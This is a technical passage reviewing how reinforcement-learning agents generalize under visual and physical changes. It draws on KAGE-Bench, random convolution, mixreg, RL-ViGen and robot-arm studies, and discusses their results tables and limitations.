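In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game for studying one kind of visual change at a time. The character runs to the right over ground of varying height, and the agent sees a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test conditions. The conditions in each pair differ in one visual setting, such as the background or lighting, but have the same physics and rewards.

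They also prove that such a change is equivalent to a change of policy in the same task. Let ξ stand for the visual settings, and let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game draws state s as image o. If the agent's policy is π(a | o), the probability that it takes action *a* in state s is

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s),

where the sum runs over all possible images o. The theorem states that an agent playing from images under settings ξ produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, as an agent that sees the state directly and follows π_ξ.

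Suppose an agent in front of a pit jumps with probability 0.9 on a black background and 0.2 on a purple one. On purple, it behaves exactly like an agent in the original game that jumps only 20% of the time. If the game picks one of two shades of purple at random, and the agent jumps with probability 0.2 on one and 0.4 on the other, its overall probability of jumping is 0.3.

The proof relies on an image affecting the rest of the game only through the action. Once the state and the action are known, the same physics determines the next state under every setting. Averaging over the images therefore gives the right action probabilities at each step, and the rest of the sequence follows. The theorem assumes that the agent acts on the current image alone, so it doesn't apply as stated to agents that remember earlier frames.

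An appearance shift can thus lower the score only if it changes the agent's action probabilities in at least one state, even if it also changes the network's internal features. This supports measuring invariance by action probabilities, as Raileanu and colleagues did, instead of by internal features. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a new layout, which contains states the agent has never learned to handle.

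### Losses by type of change

Cherepanov and colleagues trained plain PPO for 25 million steps, with ten runs for each pair. A run succeeds if the character covers a distance of 490 within 500 steps. The table shows averages for each group of changes, with losses relative to the training condition.

| What changes | Success in training | Success in test | Loss in success | Loss in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
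| Filters over the image | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 21% |
| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4% |
| The character's appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2% |

The benchmark's third group is named "layout", but its only pair differs in platform colour, which changes from cyan to red, so the group doesn't test new arrangements of platforms.

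Success falls much more than distance because the threshold is strict. A perfect run covers about 500, so an agent that loses more than about ten steps fails. With all colour removed, agents still covered 436 on average but succeeded only 2% of the time because they were a little too slow. Under a filter, many trained agents do worse than a policy that always presses right and jump, which succeeds 59% of the time without using the image but incurs a heavy penalty for jumping.

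The scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best value a run reached at any checkpoint, and the stated settings imply about five checkpoints per run. The ranking of the groups also depends on how strong the changes are. For example, the brightness and hue filters are at the top of their ranges. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after trying many settings on the same type of PPO agent, and they warn against treating the ranking as universal.

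The filters are a good place to apply the coverage test, because the benchmark's configuration file defines most of them.

| Filter | What it does | Covered by random convolution | Loss in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation 0 | Removes all colour | Roughly | 98.0% |
| Hue shift of 180° | Swaps each hue for its opposite | Roughly | 98.8% |
| Brightness | Adds the same amount everywhere | No | 95.6% |
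| Contrast | Stretches values away from mid-grey | No | 91.5% |
| Noise | Adds a random amount to each pixel | No | 85.6% |
| Vignette | Darkens the edges | No | 80.0% |
| Pixelation | Merges pixels into larger blocks | No | 34.3% |

The match is only approximate because the benchmark removes saturation by setting all three channels to the largest one, and the largest of three numbers isn't a weighted sum. But if a scene contains only black, cyan and teal, green is never smaller than the other channels, so a kernel that copies green into all three gives the same result. Another simple kernel can reproduce the hue shift, which turns cyan into red.

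Both of these filters eliminate nearly all of plain PPO's successes, so random convolution should be able to help a lot there. For the other five, it would have to help indirectly.

### What three backgrounds add to one

The background pairs show how much the choice of training images matters.

| Training background | Test background | Loss in success |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 98.9% |
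| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 18.8% |
| Black | 128 pictures | 93.3% |
| One picture | Another picture | 9.6% |
| Three pictures | Another picture | −1.3% |

Success on the same new colours was 0.01 after training on black alone and 0.65 after training on red, green and blue. The loss in success fell from 98.9% to 18.8%. The new colours are closer to the range of the three training colours than to black; purple, for example, lies between red and blue.

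Black seems to be an unusually bad training background, so the number of colours may not be the whole explanation. Agents trained on one picture lost only 9.6% when tested on another. A picture scrolls behind the character, so the agent sees similar jumps against many colours and patterns, whereas black always looks the same. No pair uses a single colour other than black for training, so the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

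Random convolution gives a picture a new colour scheme with every draw, but it leaves a black background black. An agent trained on black backgrounds would therefore see platforms and characters in new colours but get almost no practice with new backgrounds.

### Improvement on changes that aren't covered

In the single-level CoinRun experiment by Lee and colleagues, agents trained with the random layer on a desert background succeeded more than twice as often as plain PPO agents on new backgrounds such as outer space. They did so even though no 3 by 3 convolution can turn an image of a desert into one of outer space.

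This is probably because thousands of colour schemes favour rules based on features such as an obstacle's outline. Such a rule also works against an outer-space background if the outline is still visible. In terms of the KAGE-Bench theorem, the action probabilities stay about the same because the new background doesn't change the features that determine them.

This kind of generalization fails when the test disturbs those features. KAGE-Bench has a clear example in its distracting objects, which were absent in training:

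| Distracting objects in the test | Loss in success |
|---|---|
| 27 kinds of character standing in the level | 0.0% |
| Copies of the agent's character standing in the level | 1.4% |
| Copies of the agent's character that follow the camera | 31.4% |
| Circles like the agent's, but indigo instead of teal | 42.4% |
| Seven shapes identical to the agent's | 92.0% |

Learning to ignore appearance can't help an agent tell itself apart from seven identical shapes. It could even hurt with the indigo circles, because they differ from the agent's own circle mainly in colour.

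An agent may also learn to ignore only the kind of change it trained on. Cherepanov and colleagues tested five existing methods on the eight hardest pairs. One of the methods, RAD with randomly coloured boxes, did better than plain PPO on seven pairs. The table shows the loss in success on five of these pairs.

| Change in the test | Plain PPO | RAD with coloured boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes identical to the agent's | 92.0% | 66.0% |
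| Four lamps | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Brightness | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Hue shift of 180° | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Red platforms instead of cyan | 62.8% | 96.0% |

The boxes help most with changes that affect parts of the picture, such as extra shapes and lamps, and hardly at all with a global change of hue. They make performance much worse with red platforms, possibly because the agent learned to treat unusually coloured rectangles as clutter and a red platform looks like one. The comparison is imperfect because the RAD agents ran on different code and, unlike plain PPO, succeeded every time in training.

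The other four methods were RAD with random crops resized to the full frame, CURL, DrQ and SVEA. None of them learned the game, with success rates of about 0.01 even in training. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that moving the image around hides how far away the next ledge is and when to jump. The benchmark didn't test random convolution or mixreg, so it can support predictions about them but doesn't yet provide direct evidence.

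### When colour carries meaning

A perturbation that covers a test-time change can still do damage in games that use colour as information. For example, the greyscale recipe turns a gold coin (red 1.0, green 0.8, blue 0.2) into a grey of 0.79 and a silver coin (0.8 in every channel) into a grey of 0.80. An agent that sees these frames can't rely on colour to tell the coins apart.

Lee and colleagues tested a version of CoinRun in which the agent has to collect a good coin, such as gold, and avoid a bad one, such as silver. The level layout was fixed, and only the background changed at test time. Agents with the random layer learned the task and did much better than plain PPO on new backgrounds.

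However, we can learn little about colour from this result. Lee and colleagues explain that the agent could use other cues, such as location. If the layout never changes and the good coin is always in the same place, the agent can go there without telling gold from silver. The experiment shows that random convolution does no harm when another cue identifies the right object. Swapping the two coins at random would have been a harder and more useful test.

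They acknowledge that the method would fail in an extreme case where good and bad objects differ only in colour. For such tasks they suggest using more clean frames, so that the agent can learn the true colours. But more clean frames mean less variation, and in the larger CoinRun experiment, one clean frame in ten worked best on unseen themes.

An agent might also recover the true colours by comparing objects within a frame. If it knows how the character and the ground normally look, it could infer something about the current random convolution from their altered colours and use that to identify the coin. The coin experiment does not test whether agents learn to do this.

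Tasks that depend on matching colours are easier. Lee and colleagues give no results for the DeepMind Lab puzzle of coloured keys and doors, but they expect their method to cope with it because equal colours still match after a random convolution. The match is less exact for a key only a few pixels wide, and the argument doesn't extend to fixed colour rules, such as "red ships are enemies".

Mixreg also has trouble with colour. In their reply to the reviewers, Wang and colleagues reported that it struggles in Plunder, where colour distinguishes the enemy ships the player must sink from the friendly ships the player must spare. Blending two frames gives ships in-between colours, and the blended frame's training target mixes the consequences of firing at different ships.

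They also reported difficulties in maze-like games, including Maze and Miner. A blend of two mazes shows the walls of both, so a corridor open in one may look half blocked by the other. The correct move depends on which passages are open, and an average of the two targets doesn't describe a route through either maze.

These problems probably depend on how strongly the frames are mixed. Jiang and colleagues used α = 0.01, which leaves nearly every frame looking ordinary. In their tests, mixreg scored slightly below plain PPO on Maze but above it on Miner and Plunder. Weaker mixing may have removed some of the harm, although the training set-ups differed in other ways.

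### When the dynamics change

Lee and colleagues also tried a version of their method on changes in physics, using two tasks in which the agent receives a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of images. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Hopper, it makes a one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible. The random layer multiplies each number by its own factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and the factors change at every training iteration. The numbers keep their signs, so the agent can still tell which way the pole is leaning.

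The CartPole agent trained with the standard settings, including a push force of 10, and was tested with forces from 1 to 5 and from 15 to 20, as well as different pole lengths and masses. The Hopper agent trained with masses of 1 to 5 and was tested with masses of 6 to 8. In both tasks, random scaling improved performance under the new physics and left training performance about the same. Each method had three runs, and the results appear only as curves.

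One reason altering the inputs can help with new physics is that both changes can have the same effect on a controller. Suppose a robot pushes in proportion to the speed it measures. A reading that is 20% too high then produces the same push as a motor that is 20% too strong, so training with wrong readings also prepares the robot for a change in motor strength. This can't be the full explanation in CartPole, where every push has the same strength and the test forces differ from the standard one by at least 50%. Random scaling may also discourage finely tuned controllers that work only under one set of conditions.

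The experiment supports randomly scaling measured positions and speeds. It doesn't show that random convolution of images helps with changes in physics. Recolouring a frame doesn't expose the agent to a heavier pole or a slippery road.

### When the camera, the road or the table moves

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods on tasks that include driving, indoor navigation and robot control. The eight don't include random convolution or mixreg, but several use other image augmentations. Each method had five training runs.

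In one test, the camera moved while a simulated robot hand opened a door, used a hammer or turned a pen. With small changes, all the methods kept some of their performance. Yuan and colleagues credit the random image shifts in training, which fits the coverage test, since shifting an image resembles a small camera movement. With large changes in position, angle and field of view, nearly every method failed, with the exception of SGQN, which uses saliency maps in training to focus on the parts of the image that matter for the decision. Yuan and colleagues think this helps it follow the shapes and relative positions of objects.

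*VIGOR* reports a similar limit for camera rotations, which sharply reduced the returns of every method in its comparison, including its own.

Yuan and colleagues also trained driving agents on highways and tested them on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts, where all eight methods performed poorly. The test weather was hard rain at sunset according to the main text, but the same as in training according to the appendix. If the weather did change, part of the loss in performance comes from appearance. Every method also failed when tested on a different robot arm, even though the controller gave the actions the same meaning on each arm. Yuan and colleagues point out that new roads and new robot bodies affect the available actions or what those actions do, as well as the image.

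Wang (2025) separates these factors more clearly in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, which trained robot-arm policies on six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and assembling parts. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by trial and error, and the variation came from the simulator instead of from filters on finished images. Wang trained each policy with one kind of variation and then tested it on all four. The table shows average success rates.

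| Varied in training | New camera positions | New lighting | New table textures | New table heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Camera position | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Lighting | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Table texture | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Table height | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Varying the visuals during training did little to improve success at new table heights. Varying the lighting raised the success rate from 0.50 to 0.53, which is within the noise for 50 attempts per task, and varying textures and camera positions lowered it. Only training with different table heights clearly improved it.

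Wang concludes that the different kinds of variation reinforce one another, but the visual columns offer little support for this. Training with one visual change raised success under another by at most 0.04, and in one case halved it. The policies learned to cope with the particular change they were trained on rather than to ignore appearance in general. The contrast with CoinRun shows that adding visual variety doesn't automatically produce broad invariance. Random convolution may be better at producing it than varying the lighting or the table alone, because it changes every colour in the frame at once.

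*GreenWAM* (2026), which presents a robot control model, explains why table height is different. If the table is 3 cm higher or lower, the arm has to follow a different path. Augmentation changes the image but keeps the recorded states and actions, so it adds no examples of that path. The path also has to be accurate. Replaying expert movements with random joint errors of 0.1 radians succeeded only 30% of the time.

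New backgrounds lowered the robot's success by 12%, compared with 8% for new table heights. Augmentation could address the backgrounds, and replacing them in training images raised success in randomized scenes by 13.1%. To handle new table heights, the robot needs demonstrations at other heights, and an agent that learns by trial and error needs a simulator that moves the table.
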